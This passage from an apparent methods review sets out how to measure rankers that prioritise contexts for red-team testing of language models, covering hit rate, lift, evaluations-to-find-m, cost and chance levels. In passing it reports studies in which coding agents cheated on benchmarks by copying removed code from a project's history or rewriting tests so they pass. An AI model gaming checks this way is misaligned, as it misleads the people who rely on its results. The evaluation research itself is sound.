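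Testers can report that average instead of the result of one arbitrary order. Suppose $K_0$ contexts score above the tied group and $h_0$ of them are harmful, and the group has $K_t$ contexts, of which $h_t$ are harmful. With a budget of $K$ evaluations that runs out inside the group, the expected number found is

$$h_0 + (K - K_0)\,\frac{h_t}{K_t}.$$

A simpler method is to shuffle the pool before sorting it, with a random seed chosen in advance. Broadwater and Broadwater break ties by prompt ID, which is reproducible but could favour some kinds of prompt if the IDs follow the benchmark's categories. The tie-breaking rule probably matters for one of their baselines, which scores each prompt by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had failed. That score has only 21 possible values for thousands of prompts, so a large tied group is likely at the cut-off.

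### Hidden failures in AIRBench

Broadwater and Broadwater used hit rate and lift to measure how well they could find *hidden failures*. These are AIRBench prompts that had no failures in five responses but at least one in 150 new responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Ranking only the prompts that passed the five-response test is probably harder than ranking the whole benchmark, because that test had already removed most of the prompts that fail often.

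Their main ranker was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For each prompt, it used the 35 text features and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. They trained it to predict whether each of the first five responses would fail, and never showed it the results of the 150-response run. These are the results for the top 10%:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
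|---|---|---|
| Prompts ranked | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Prompts in the top 10% | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures found there | 201 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Highest possible hit rate | 100% | 38.1% |
| Recall | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Highest possible recall | 62.4% | 100% |
| Lift, with 95% interval | 2.54 (2.30 to 2.81) | 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36) |

The hit rate for Qwen is almost six times Gemma's, but most of this gap comes from the base rates. Qwen has more hidden failures than there are places in the top 10%, while Gemma has fewer, so even a perfect ranker would have a lower hit rate on Gemma than XGBoost had on Qwen. Lift, which compares the ranking with random selection, is a fairer measure. Random selection would have found about 79 hidden failures for Qwen and 21 for Gemma. The ranking found roughly two and a half times as many for Qwen and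 nearly twice as many for Gemma. These results were 40.8% of the attainable maximum for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, which leaves a lot of room for improvement on both.

The researchers compared 17 ranking methods, including several much simpler than XGBoost. The main ones found this many hidden failures in the top 10%:

| Ranking method | Qwen: found | Qwen: lift | Gemma: found | Gemma: lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
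| Random (expected) | 79 | 1.00 | 21 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 0.82 | 35 | 1.64 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text | 129 | 1.63 | 33 | 1.54 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 190 | 2.40 | 36 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that failed | 183 | 2.31 | 39 | 1.82 |
| XGBoost, text features only | 196 | 2.48 | 24 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text | 201 | 2.54 | 40 | 1.87 |
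| XGBoost, all features | 198 | 2.50 | 44 | 2.06 |

The similarity methods did almost as well as XGBoost. On Gemma, ranking prompts by the number of failures among their 20 nearest prompts found 39 hidden failures, compared with 40 for XGBoost. These methods require only an embedding model and a list of known failures, with no predictor to train, so they are a sensible baseline for more complicated rankers. Prompt length is a worse baseline because testing the longest prompts first helped on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Qwen. The text features alone were nearly as good as the full set on Qwen but almost useless on Gemma, so a ranker that works on one model may need retesting on another.

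The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They found no record that they had chosen the embedding and text features as their main set before seeing the results of the 150-response run, and they did not test the differences between methods for statistical significance. When computing their intervals, they also held the ranker's scores fixed and treated prompts with the same intent as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

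Judge errors could affect the result more than the choice of ranker. Compared with a human on 200 responses, the judge caught 76% of the failures, and 81% of the responses it flagged were failures. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.60. But if the judge wrongly flagged one in 4,000 harmless responses, about 200 of the 5,610 Gemma prompts would be wrongly counted as hidden failures, nearly as many as the study found. A check of 200 responses is far too small to rule out that error rate.

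Random errors of this kind would pull the lift towards 1, so they can't explain why the ranking beat random selection. Errors shared by the judge and the ranker could explain it. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that the same judge's errors may affect both the labels used to train the ranker and those used to test it.

The researchers also caution against treating a low score as evidence that a prompt is safe. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%. The grouped split by intent suggests that the predictor can handle new intents within AIRBench, but not that it would work on real user traffic or in a new domain. The 10% budget also excludes the work needed to rank the prompts. Testing the top 493 Qwen prompts took 73,950 responses, but the ranking first required 28,470 responses from the five-response run, plus judging them and training the predictor.

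A smaller experiment used Qwen and the 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, with five responses per prompt and then 20 more. The researchers ran it with and without a safety instruction and judged each version by two criteria, which gave four results. The highest lift in the top 10% was 4.98, but this came from finding one of only two hidden failures. In the other three results, the ranking found two or three of between 8 and 21 hidden failures, for lifts between 1.25 and 2.46. None of the four results rules out a ranking no better than random selection.

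## Counting the evaluations needed to find a fixed number of harmful contexts

The hit rate gives the number of harmful contexts found within a given evaluation budget. Testers often need to know the reverse, such as how many evaluations it will take to find ten harmful contexts. *Evaluations-to-find-m* gives this number. It equals $r_m$, the rank of the $m$-th harmful context. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value is $m$.

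Both measures come from the *cumulative discovery curve*, which plots the number of harmful contexts found against the number of evaluations. For recall at $f$, testers pick a number of evaluations and read the height of the curve there. For evaluations-to-find-$m$, they pick a number of harmful contexts and read how many evaluations it takes for the curve to reach it. Broadwater and Broadwater plot the curve for their AIRBench rankings as percentages, so a random order follows the diagonal and every ranking ends at 100% on both axes.

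In the pool of 10,000, the three rankings need this many evaluations:

| Ranking | $m=1$ | $m=10$ | $m=50$ | $m=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 2,870 | 9,970 |
| B | 70 | 700 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| C | 501 | 510 | 550 | 600 |

Finding ten harmful contexts takes 51 times as many evaluations with C as with A, but finding fifty takes five times as many with A as with C. After its first 30 harmful contexts, A needs another 142 evaluations for each further one. C finds none in its first 500 evaluations and then finds one with every evaluation. A therefore needs fewer evaluations than C only for targets of up to 33 harmful contexts. Even B, whose signal is weak, needs fewer than A for targets of 59 or more.

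*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which compares programs that search for the minimum of a function, argues for fixing a target and counting the evaluations needed to reach it, rather than fixing the budget. Evaluation counts support statements such as "seven times faster", but a function value half as large has no general meaning, because nobody knows how much harder it is to reach. The argument is weaker for harmful contexts, since finding twice as many is a meaningful result. Testers can use either measure, depending on whether their budget or their target is fixed.

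### Speed-up over a random order

Evaluating this pool in random order takes 990 evaluations on average to find ten harmful contexts and about 4,950 to find fifty. A ranker's *speed-up* is this number divided by the number of evaluations the ranker needs. For ten harmful contexts, the speed-up is 99 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.9 for C. For fifty, it is 1.7 for A, 1.4 for B and 9.0 for C.

The speed-up nearly equals the lift at the rank where the search ends. C's first 550 contexts include 50 harmful ones, a hit rate of 9.1% and a lift of 9.1. Like lift, the speed-up has a ceiling that depends on the base rate. If a random order takes six evaluations on average to find the first harmful context, even a perfect ranker is only six times as fast.

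### Choosing the target

One confirmed case is enough to prove that a problem exists. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) therefore measures a search by the expected number of runs, or expected time, until the first catastrophic failure. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code removed from a software project. Using their tool Hodoscope, they noticed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 was copying the missing code from the project's history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

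We can learn little from a single harmful context about where else the model fails. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves a version of this. If positives are common enough, any method that learns to separate positives from negatives can also find one positive with the same number of labels. The reverse is false, because in some problems one label is enough to find a positive, but learning to separate positives from negatives takes many.

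About ten cases may be enough to see a pattern. On ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, Zhong and colleagues distinguished several ways of cheating by reading 12 actions. These included rewriting the tests and adding code for special cases. They then added six examples to the instructions of models that judge whether an agent cheated. The weakest judge's ROC-AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but the strongest judge's fell from 0.967 to 0.926.

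A training or test set needs more cases. PR-AUC estimates are unreliable with ten positives and still imprecise with 100, so a test set should probably have at least that many. The positives shouldn't all come from the top of the ranking under test, because the set would then leave out failures that the ranker misses.

Small targets are also sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless contexts, it will flag about five of the 500 at the top of ranking C, the first of them around rank 100. Evaluations-to-find-1 would then appear to be about 100 instead of 501. To avoid this, testers should confirm each hit before they count it.

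### Searches that end too early

With a budget of 500 evaluations, only ranking A reaches ten harmful contexts. For B and C, the result is "more than 500". Testers should report the number found alongside this lower bound, because the bound alone doesn't show that B has found seven by then and C has found none. If a pool contains fewer than $m$ harmful contexts, no ranker can reach the target, and testers need a lower target or a larger pool.

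Unfinished searches matter most when testers repeat a search, for example with new samples of contexts or a retrained ranker. Suppose they run two rankers ten times each, with a target of ten harmful contexts and a budget of 500 evaluations per run. Ranker F reaches the target in three runs, after 40, 50 and 60 evaluations, and misses it in the other seven. Ranker G reaches it in eight runs, after 120, 130, 140, 150, 160, 180, 200 and 240 evaluations.

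| | Ranker F | Ranker G |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the target | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean of those runs only | 50 | 165 |
| Median of all ten runs | more than 500 | 170 |
| All evaluations divided by successful runs | 1,217 | 290 |

Dropping the unfinished runs makes F look more than three times as fast as G, although most of F's runs never finish. The median over all runs avoids this problem because testers can calculate it knowing only that the unfinished runs need more than 500 evaluations. If at least half the runs are unfinished, as with F, testers can report only a lower bound on the median.

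The last row is the *average runtime*, which *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes as an estimate of the expected runtime, meaning the total evaluations needed when testers start again after every failed run until one succeeds. This makes sense only if a new run has a new chance of success, but rerunning a fixed ranking on the same pool repeats the same order. Hansen and colleagues warn that the figure also depends on when testers stop a run. If testers had stopped every run after 100 evaluations, F's average runtime would have been 283 instead of 1,217, and G would never have reached the target.

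### From evaluations to cost

The count of evaluations leaves out the cost of scoring the pool. Let $s$ be the price of scoring one context, $n$ the number of rollouts per evaluation, $c$ the price of a rollout and $j$ the price of judging it. Finding $m$ harmful contexts in a pool of $N$ then costs

$$\text{cost} = N s + r_m\, n\,(c + j).$$

The first term covers every context in the pool, while the second covers only those that testers evaluate. If testers have to train the ranker, they should add a term for the training.

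Suppose a rollout costs 2 cents and judging it costs 1 cent. Ranking A comes from a large model that reads each context at 5 cents apiece, and ranking B from a text feature that costs a hundredth of a cent. To find ten harmful contexts, testers would pay:

| Order | Scoring the pool | Evaluations | Total with 5 rollouts each | Total with 150 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 10 | $501.50 | $545 |
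| B | $1 | 700 | $106 | $3,151 |
| Random | $0 | 990 | $148.50 | $4,455 |

With five rollouts per context, A needs 70 times fewer evaluations than B but costs almost five times as much. It also costs more than evaluating contexts in random order. With 150 rollouts, A is by far the cheapest, assuming the same 100 contexts count as harmful at both rollout counts. A and B cost the same when one evaluation costs about 72 cents. An expensive score therefore makes most sense for long agent tasks or for contexts that need many rollouts.

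Counting the evaluations used for scoring also reduces the speed-up in Broadwater and Broadwater's study. Testing prompts in random order would take about 2.5 times as many rollouts to find the same number of hidden failures in Qwen as testing the top tenth of their ranking. This speed-up falls to 1.8 if the ranking's total includes the five-response run it learned from. Including that run may understate the speed-up, since the run also found hundreds of failing prompts.

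Testers can reuse a score that uses only the text of a context for the next version of the model, but they would have to recompute one that uses the model's activations.

### How soon Hodoscope reaches the first case

Hodoscope compares the logged actions of different groups of agents, such as several models on the same benchmark. A language model summarises each action, and the tool puts first the kinds of action that are more common in one group than in the others. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before the first clear case of misbehaviour. The target was copying from the project's history on Commit0 and SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, and editing the tests on ImpossibleBench. A fixed rule identified these cases in the logs. The results are averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions:

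| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the group searched | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share that misbehaved | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Rank of first case, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank of first case, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions read, Hodoscope | 0.11% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Cases in the top 20, Hodoscope | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Cases in the top 20, random order | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

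The speed-up for finding the first case is between 6 and 23 times. On Commit0 it is the maximum possible, because Hodoscope ranked a case first in every run. The share of actions read is a poor way to compare the benchmarks, because their pools differ in size. The share is lowest on ImpossibleBench, which has a much larger pool, even though the reviewer reads the most actions there.

Hodoscope's advantage over a random order is smaller for the top 20, which contains about six times as many cases on ImpossibleBench but less than twice as many on the other two. After the first action, Hodoscope prefers actions unlike those it has already chosen, to give the reviewer variety. Someone who wanted twenty examples of one exploit would gain much less from this order than someone who wanted only one example.

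A version of the tool that did not compare groups took 62 actions on average to reach the first case on ImpossibleBench, with a standard deviation of 72. The count can't be below 1, so a spread that large means a few runs took many more actions than the average. The median would describe a typical run better.

The tool's cost matters too. Processing 11,855 actions for the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35. With the tool, the reviewer read 26 fewer actions to find the first case, which works out to $1.35 per action saved. If reading an action takes a minute and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, reading in random order would have been slightly cheaper. A version with cheaper models reached the first case at rank 4 instead of 3, and would probably be worth its price even for a single exploit.

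### Ten copies of one failure

Evaluations-to-find-10 counts ten wordings of the same fault as ten discoveries. Suppose the first 30 harmful contexts in ranking A are three faults in ten wordings each, and the other 70 are each a different fault. A finds ten harmful contexts in ten evaluations but needs 1,024 to find ten different faults. If the same harmful contexts fill ranking B's harmful ranks in random order, B finds ten different faults in about 800 evaluations, so it beats A when repeated faults are counted only once.

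Auditors have the same problem when they check a company's accounts for errors and fraud. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies and ranked the entries with nine detectors. In the largest ledger, with about 280,000 entries, three detectors averaged 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries. At least 95.8 of these were of one kind, entries in an account the company had never used. A detector that compared each entry with its nearest neighbours found only 34 anomalies, but of at least two kinds.

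To expose this, they use the *first-hit rank* of each kind, which is evaluations-to-find-1 calculated separately for that kind. The highest of these ranks is the number of entries an auditor must read to see every kind at least once. They measured it on a synthetic ledger with 102,429 entries and eight kinds of anomaly. The nearest-neighbour detector found 215 anomalies in the first 1,000 entries, more than any other detector, but didn't reach the last kind until rank 4,641. That kind had only 20 entries, and a random order would reach one of them at about rank 4,900. A simpler detector, which looks for rare values in each field, found only 67 anomalies in the first 1,000 entries but reached all eight kinds within the first 1,386.

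Rankings D and E from the discussion of PR-AUC differ in the same way. In D, the first context leads to dangerous medical advice, but testers would have to go past rank 500 to find a backdoor. In E, the first medical context is at rank 51 and the first backdoor is at rank 55, so E does better on first-hit ranks.

First-hit ranks require a list of kinds, which testers may not have. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct failures in two other ways. Its tool, DreamTest, searches for situations where a trained agent will fail. The tool learns from the agent's training log how a run unfolds, predicts runs from new starting conditions, and scores each by how likely it is to end in failure. The paper tests it on agents that park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright, or drive a car around a track, with 50 real simulator runs per search.

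The count excludes failures already in the training log. On the driving task, this greatly lowered the count for a genetic algorithm, which makes small changes to known failures and keeps those with the highest scores. It produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs on average, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log, so only 3.8 were new. Ranking 3,000 fresh configurations with the same scores and running the top 50 gave 12.2 new failures.

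A configuration counts as new if any of its numbers differs after rounding to four decimal places, so near-copies can still count as new. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the new failures by what happened in the run, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the road over time. The genetic algorithm's new failures fell into an average of 1.1 groups, and those from the ranking fell into 4.8. These averages depend on how finely the failures are divided, so they repeated the count with every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest covered the most groups in most of these comparisons, though not with the genetic algorithm on the driving task.

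With its best search method for each task, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving. The best rival that also used a learned score found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. DreamTest's median number of runs to the first failure ranged from 1.5 to 12.5, depending on the task and search method. The rivals' medians ranged from 1 to 48, and some found no failure in 50 runs.

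The number of simulator runs can be a poor measure of how long a method takes. On the driving task, one search method took 30 to 40 hours to choose and run its 50 configurations, while ranking took less than half an hour and found more new failures. The search method spent most of the extra time on failed attempts to construct valid roads, which don't count as runs because they never reached the simulator.

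For language models, testers could group failures by the fault behind them, or by similarity if they don't know the fault, and count how many evaluations it takes to find $m$ groups. They should choose the grouping before they compare rankers, because a finer grouping will favour a ranker that finds many variants of the same failure.

### Re-ranking after each result

With a fixed ranking, testers can read evaluations-to-find-$m$ for every $m$ from one labelled list. If a search re-ranks the remaining contexts as results come in, its order depends on what it finds, so testers have to run it, or simulate it on a labelled pool by revealing each label only when the search reaches that context. They then count the evaluations it takes to find $m$ harmful contexts. This count may change with the starting order and with how often the search re-ranks.

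Re-ranking items during a search can save many evaluations. *Active Covering* (2021) analyses searches for every positive in a pool of $n$ items. One method labels a random sample, then ranks the other items once by their distance from the nearest positive in that sample. Its excess evaluations grow roughly as $n^{D/(D+1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the data. A search that updates its ranking as it finds positives has excess evaluations that grow no faster than about $n^{(D-1)/D}$. With 10,000 items and two dimensions, these formulas give 464 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With ten dimensions, they give about 4,300 and 4,000, so re-ranking helps much less when the data have many dimensions.

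Retraining on reviewers' labels can also narrow the search. Gronewald and colleagues tested a detector that retrained after every 25 reviews. On the synthetic ledger, it found an average of 50.7 anomalies in 75 reviews and 68.3 in 100, while the fixed ranking it started from had 40.0 in its first 100 entries. But the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, and in each of the three runs, one kind made up between 79% and 91% of the anomalies found. Retraining without the labels found 40.3 anomalies of 3.3 kinds, so the labels greatly increased the number of anomalies found but not the number of kinds. Three runs on one synthetic ledger are limited evidence, but the same could plausibly happen with harmful contexts. After a few successes with one fault, a search that always picks the most suspicious context will keep testing similar ones. Testers who want different faults could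 reserve part of the budget for contexts unlike any they have already found.

Re-ranking during a search also adds waiting time. With a fixed ranking, testers can run the first 100 evaluations at once, but if they re-rank after each one, they must run them one at a time. Re-ranking after every 25 would reduce this to four rounds. The search in *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) runs quicker, less reliable tests while it waits for the result of a slow one. If the quick test is twice as fast, a search with ten slow tests has time for 18 quick ones, whose results help it choose the next slow test. For a language model, testers could run a single rollout in each of several contexts while a full evaluation of 150 rollouts is still running.

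## What a random ranking scores, and how scores change with the base rate

Ranking B reaches its first harmful context at rank 70, while a random order of the same pool needs 99 evaluations on average to reach one. A score means little without the *chance level*, which is the expected value of the measure when every order of the pool is equally likely. The chance level can depend on the number of contexts, $N$, and the number of harmful ones, $R$.

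### Chance levels of the simpler measures

In a random order, each rank holds a harmful context with probability $R/N$. The top $fN$ contexts therefore contain $fR$ harmful ones on average, which gives a hit rate of $R/N$, a recall of $f$ and a lift of 1. The share of the attainable maximum is, on average, $f$ or $R/N$, whichever is larger.

A random ranking has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5 in every pool, because each ranking is as likely as its reverse and their two scores average 0.5. If one scores 0.7, for example, the other scores 0.3.

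For evaluations-to-find-$m$, picture the harmful contexts as dividers that split the $N-R$ harmless ones into $R+1$ groups, some of them possibly empty. In a random order, every group has the same expected size, $(N-R)/(R+1)$. Testers who want $m$ harmful contexts have to go through $m$ of these groups and the $m$ harmful contexts themselves, so the expected number of evaluations is

$$m\,\frac{N-R}{R+1} + m = \frac{m(N+1)}{R+1}.$$

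When $R$ is large, this is close to $m$ divided by the base rate. With 100 harmful contexts in a pool of 10,000, finding the first one takes 99 evaluations on average, close to the 100 you get by dividing 1 by the base rate. With a single harmful context, it takes about 5,000, half of the 10,000 you get by dividing.

### Average precision under a random order

*Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that the expected average precision of a random ranking is higher than the base rate, which researchers often use as the chance level. With five documents, two of them relevant, the mean average precision over the ten possible orders is 0.593, while the base rate is 0.40. This happens because average precision uses the precision only at ranks that hold a relevant document, and that document counts towards its own precision. If a relevant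 document is at rank 1, for example, the precision there is always 100%.

Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the exact value. Rank $i$ holds a harmful context with probability $R/N$. If it does, each of the $i-1$ ranks above it holds one of the other harmful contexts with probability $(R-1)/(N-1)$, so the expected precision at rank $i$ is

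$$\frac{1}{i}\left(1 + (i-1)\frac{R-1}{N-1}\right).$$

Multiplying by $R/N$, adding up over all ranks and dividing by $R$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{R-1}{N-1}(N - H_N) + H_N\right],$$

where $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ is the $N$-th harmonic number, about 9.79 for a pool of 10,000. For Bestgen's five documents, the formula gives 0.5925, which matches his count.

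The same formula can be written as the base rate plus a correction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}] = \frac{R}{N} + \frac{(N-R)(H_N-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

When harm is rare, the correction hardly depends on $R$. In a pool of 10,000 it is about 0.0009, which is negligible next to a base rate of 10% but nine times a base rate of 0.01%. Bestgen concludes that the base rate is an excellent approximation for collections of at least 600 documents because the error is then below 0.01, but an error that small can still exceed the base rate when positives are few. With one relevant document among 600, the chance level is 0.0116 and the base rate is 0.0017.

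*Expected Average Precision* (Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu, 2004) gives a related formula that lets each rank have its own probability of relevance, as long as the ranks are independent. The formula can predict the average precision of a ranker whose scores are reliable probabilities. It is less exact when there are very few harmful contexts. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every rank and $R$ set to 1, it gives 0.00108 instead of the exact value of 0.00098, because it allows for a second harmful context when the pool contains only one.

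Average precision has a different chance level when it is computed only over the top $k$ ranks. Manzhos and colleagues divide the summed precisions by $k$ or the number of harmful contexts $R$, whichever is smaller. In the pool of 10,000 with 100 harmful contexts, the chance level is then 0.0006 over the top 100, compared with 0.011 over the whole pool. A ranker that scores 0.01 over the top 100 is therefore about sixteen times better than chance, but a tester who compared that score with the base rate, also 0.01, could conclude that the ranker has no signal.

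### How far luck can move a score

A single random order can score far from the chance level, especially when the pool has few harmful contexts. These figures are for a pool of 10,000:

| Harmful contexts | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average precision, mean | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.0019 | 0.00098 |
| Average precision, standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
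| ROC-AUC, mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ROC-AUC, standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Evaluations to the first find, mean | 10 | 99 | 909 | 5,000 |
| Evaluations to the first find, median | 7 | 69 | 670 | 5,000 |
| Evaluations for a 95% chance of a find | 29 | 294 | 2,588 | 9,500 |

The standard deviation of ROC-AUC is $\sqrt{(N+1)/(12R(N-R))}$, and the one for average precision comes from a longer formula by Manzhos and colleagues.

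At a base rate of 1%, testers searching at random need about 100 draws on average to find a harmful context, and about three times as many to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they draw contexts independently, the chance of finding no harmful contexts in $n$ draws is $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. In the pool of 10,000, they need 294 draws because they never test the same context twice.

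With ten or fewer harmful contexts, the standard deviation of average precision across random orders is larger than its mean. Most random orders score below the mean, and a few score far above it. In a pool with ten harmful contexts, one random order in a thousand has a harmful context at rank 1, and that context alone adds 0.10 to the score, more than fifty times the chance level.

Small counts also make lift unreliable. If testers evaluate 100 contexts from the pool with ten harmful ones, finding just one gives a lift of 10, and a random order achieves that about 10% of the time. If the pool has 100 harmful contexts, 100 evaluations in random order find none 36% of the time and three or more 8% of the time.

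Ranking B's weak signal is much clearer in its ROC-AUC, which is five standard deviations above chance, than in its PR-AUC, which is a little under two standard deviations above chance.

### One ranker at three base rates

A ranker can separate harmful from harmless contexts equally well in several pools and still get very different scores. Suppose its scores for harmless contexts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful contexts follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

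$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A shift of $d = 1.81$ gives a ROC-AUC of 0.90.

To find the hit rate in the top 1% at a base rate $\pi$, we look for the score threshold $t$ that 1% of the pool exceeds:

$$\pi\,[1-\Phi(t-d)] + (1-\pi)\,[1-\Phi(t)] = 0.01.$$

The first term is the share of the pool that is harmful and above the threshold, and dividing it by 0.01 gives the hit rate. For very large pools, the results are:

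| Base rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hit rate in the top 1% | 92% | 27% | 3.0% |
| Lift | 9.2 | 27 | 30 |
| Hit rate minus base rate, in points | 82 | 26 | 2.9 |
| PR-AUC | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| PR-AUC divided by base rate | 6.0 | 20 | 38 |

The ranker separates the two classes equally well in all three pools, but someone who saw only the hit rates would think it had failed at 0.1%. Comparing each score with chance can also mislead, because the result depends on how testers make the comparison. Lift rises as harm gets rarer, partly because it can't exceed 10 when a tenth of the pool is harmful, so the ranker looks best at finding the rarest harm. The difference between the hit rate and the base rate falls from 82 points to 3 as harm gets rarer, which makes the ranker look best at finding the most common harm.

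The change in hit rate still matters to anyone running a search. With 100 evaluations, testers find 92 harmful contexts in the first pool and three in the last. A measure that depends on the base rate is therefore right for planning a search, but it should not be used to decide whether a ranker works better on one kind of harm than on another.

Measures that involve choosing a threshold depend on the base rate too. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated 100,000 items from two normally distributed classes and reduced the share of positives from 30% to 1%. The highest achievable Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and true labels, fell from 0.665 to 0.321. The threshold that maximized it caught 77% of the positives at the 30% base rate but only 32% at the 1% base rate.

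### PR-AUC values from different pools

The failure rates in Thoria and colleagues' study of wrong answers range from 5% to 84%. At 5%, a PR-AUC of 0.5 would be about ten times the chance level. At 84%, no ranking could score that low, because the worst possible ranking scores 0.65.

The study mostly avoids this problem. To test whether the early part of a model's reasoning predicts failure better than the whole, Thoria and colleagues compare two PR-AUCs from the same model on the same questions, so the failure rate is the same for both. They also average these differences over 23 combinations of model and benchmark and get a gain of 0.013. That average is harder to interpret, because the same gain is a larger improvement over chance at a low failure rate than at a high one.

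The study uses the failure rate as the chance level, which is slightly too low for its smaller test sets. One model failed 43 of the 198 questions in a science benchmark, a failure rate of 0.217, but a random order would have an expected average precision of 0.237. This gap of 0.02 is larger than the study's average gain, although it doesn't affect the comparison between early and full reasoning.

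They also call PR-AUC estimates unstable when fewer than 15% of answers are wrong. This isn't a general limit on the base rate, because a larger pool can contain more positives at a lower rate. With 198 questions, 15% is about 30 failures, while a pool of 10,000 contexts has 100 positives at a base rate of 1%.

### Converting precision to another base rate

If the two classes keep their score distributions, testers can work out what precision would be at a different base rate. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, rewrites the precision formula with the ratio of positives to negatives, $r = \pi/(1-\pi)$. In terms of odds, it becomes

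$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = r\,\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

At a fixed level of recall, the true and false positive rates don't change with the base rate, so precision, expressed as odds, is proportional to the odds that a randomly chosen context is harmful.

For example, the normal-score ranker catches half of the harmful contexts at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. At a base rate of 10%, this gives a precision of 61%, or odds of 1.59. Lowering the base rate to 1% cuts the odds that a context is harmful from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The precision odds fall by the same factor to 0.144, which is a precision of 12.6%. Williams tested the method by training a classifier on simulated data and using its results on a balanced test set to predict its precision-recall curve at ten negatives per positive. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve.

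Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, apply the same idea to the whole precision-recall curve. They choose a reference base rate $\pi_0$ and count each false positive as

$$w = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}$$

false positives. The *prevalence-weighted average precision* is then

$$\text{AP}_{\pi_0} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{i + w\,(r_i - i)},$$

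where $r_i - i$ is the number of harmless contexts above the $i$-th harmful one. If $\pi_0$ equals the real base rate, $w$ is 1 and the formula gives ordinary average precision.

An alternative is to discard random contexts until the pool has the desired base rate. On credit-card data with 0.17% fraud, Siblini and colleagues found that their formula came very close to the average of 1,000 such samples. Weighting is more precise than a single sample because it uses every labelled context. In Abbasi and colleagues' study of hijacked agents, discarding positives gave a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide as weighting did.

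The reference rate can change which ranking wins. For the three rankings of the worked example, the weighted scores are:

| Ranking | 0.1% | 1% (actual) | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.302 | 0.314 | 0.417 | 0.724 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.138 | 0.589 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.475 | 0.851 |

Ranking A scores much higher than C at the actual base rate, but C scores higher at a base rate of 10%, because the 500 harmless contexts above C's block then count as only 45. A's score hardly changes when the base rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, because its top 30 contexts are all harmful.

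Siblini and colleagues found the same effect on real data. They compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, a weighted score with $\pi_0$ set to 50% ranked models more like ROC-AUC than like ordinary PR-AUC. They therefore recommend a reference rate close to the real one for choosing a model, and the lowest plausible rate for predicting the worst case in use. Testers with an enriched pool should probably set $\pi_0$ to the base rate they expect among natural contexts. If they are unsure of that rate, they can report the score at two or three rates.

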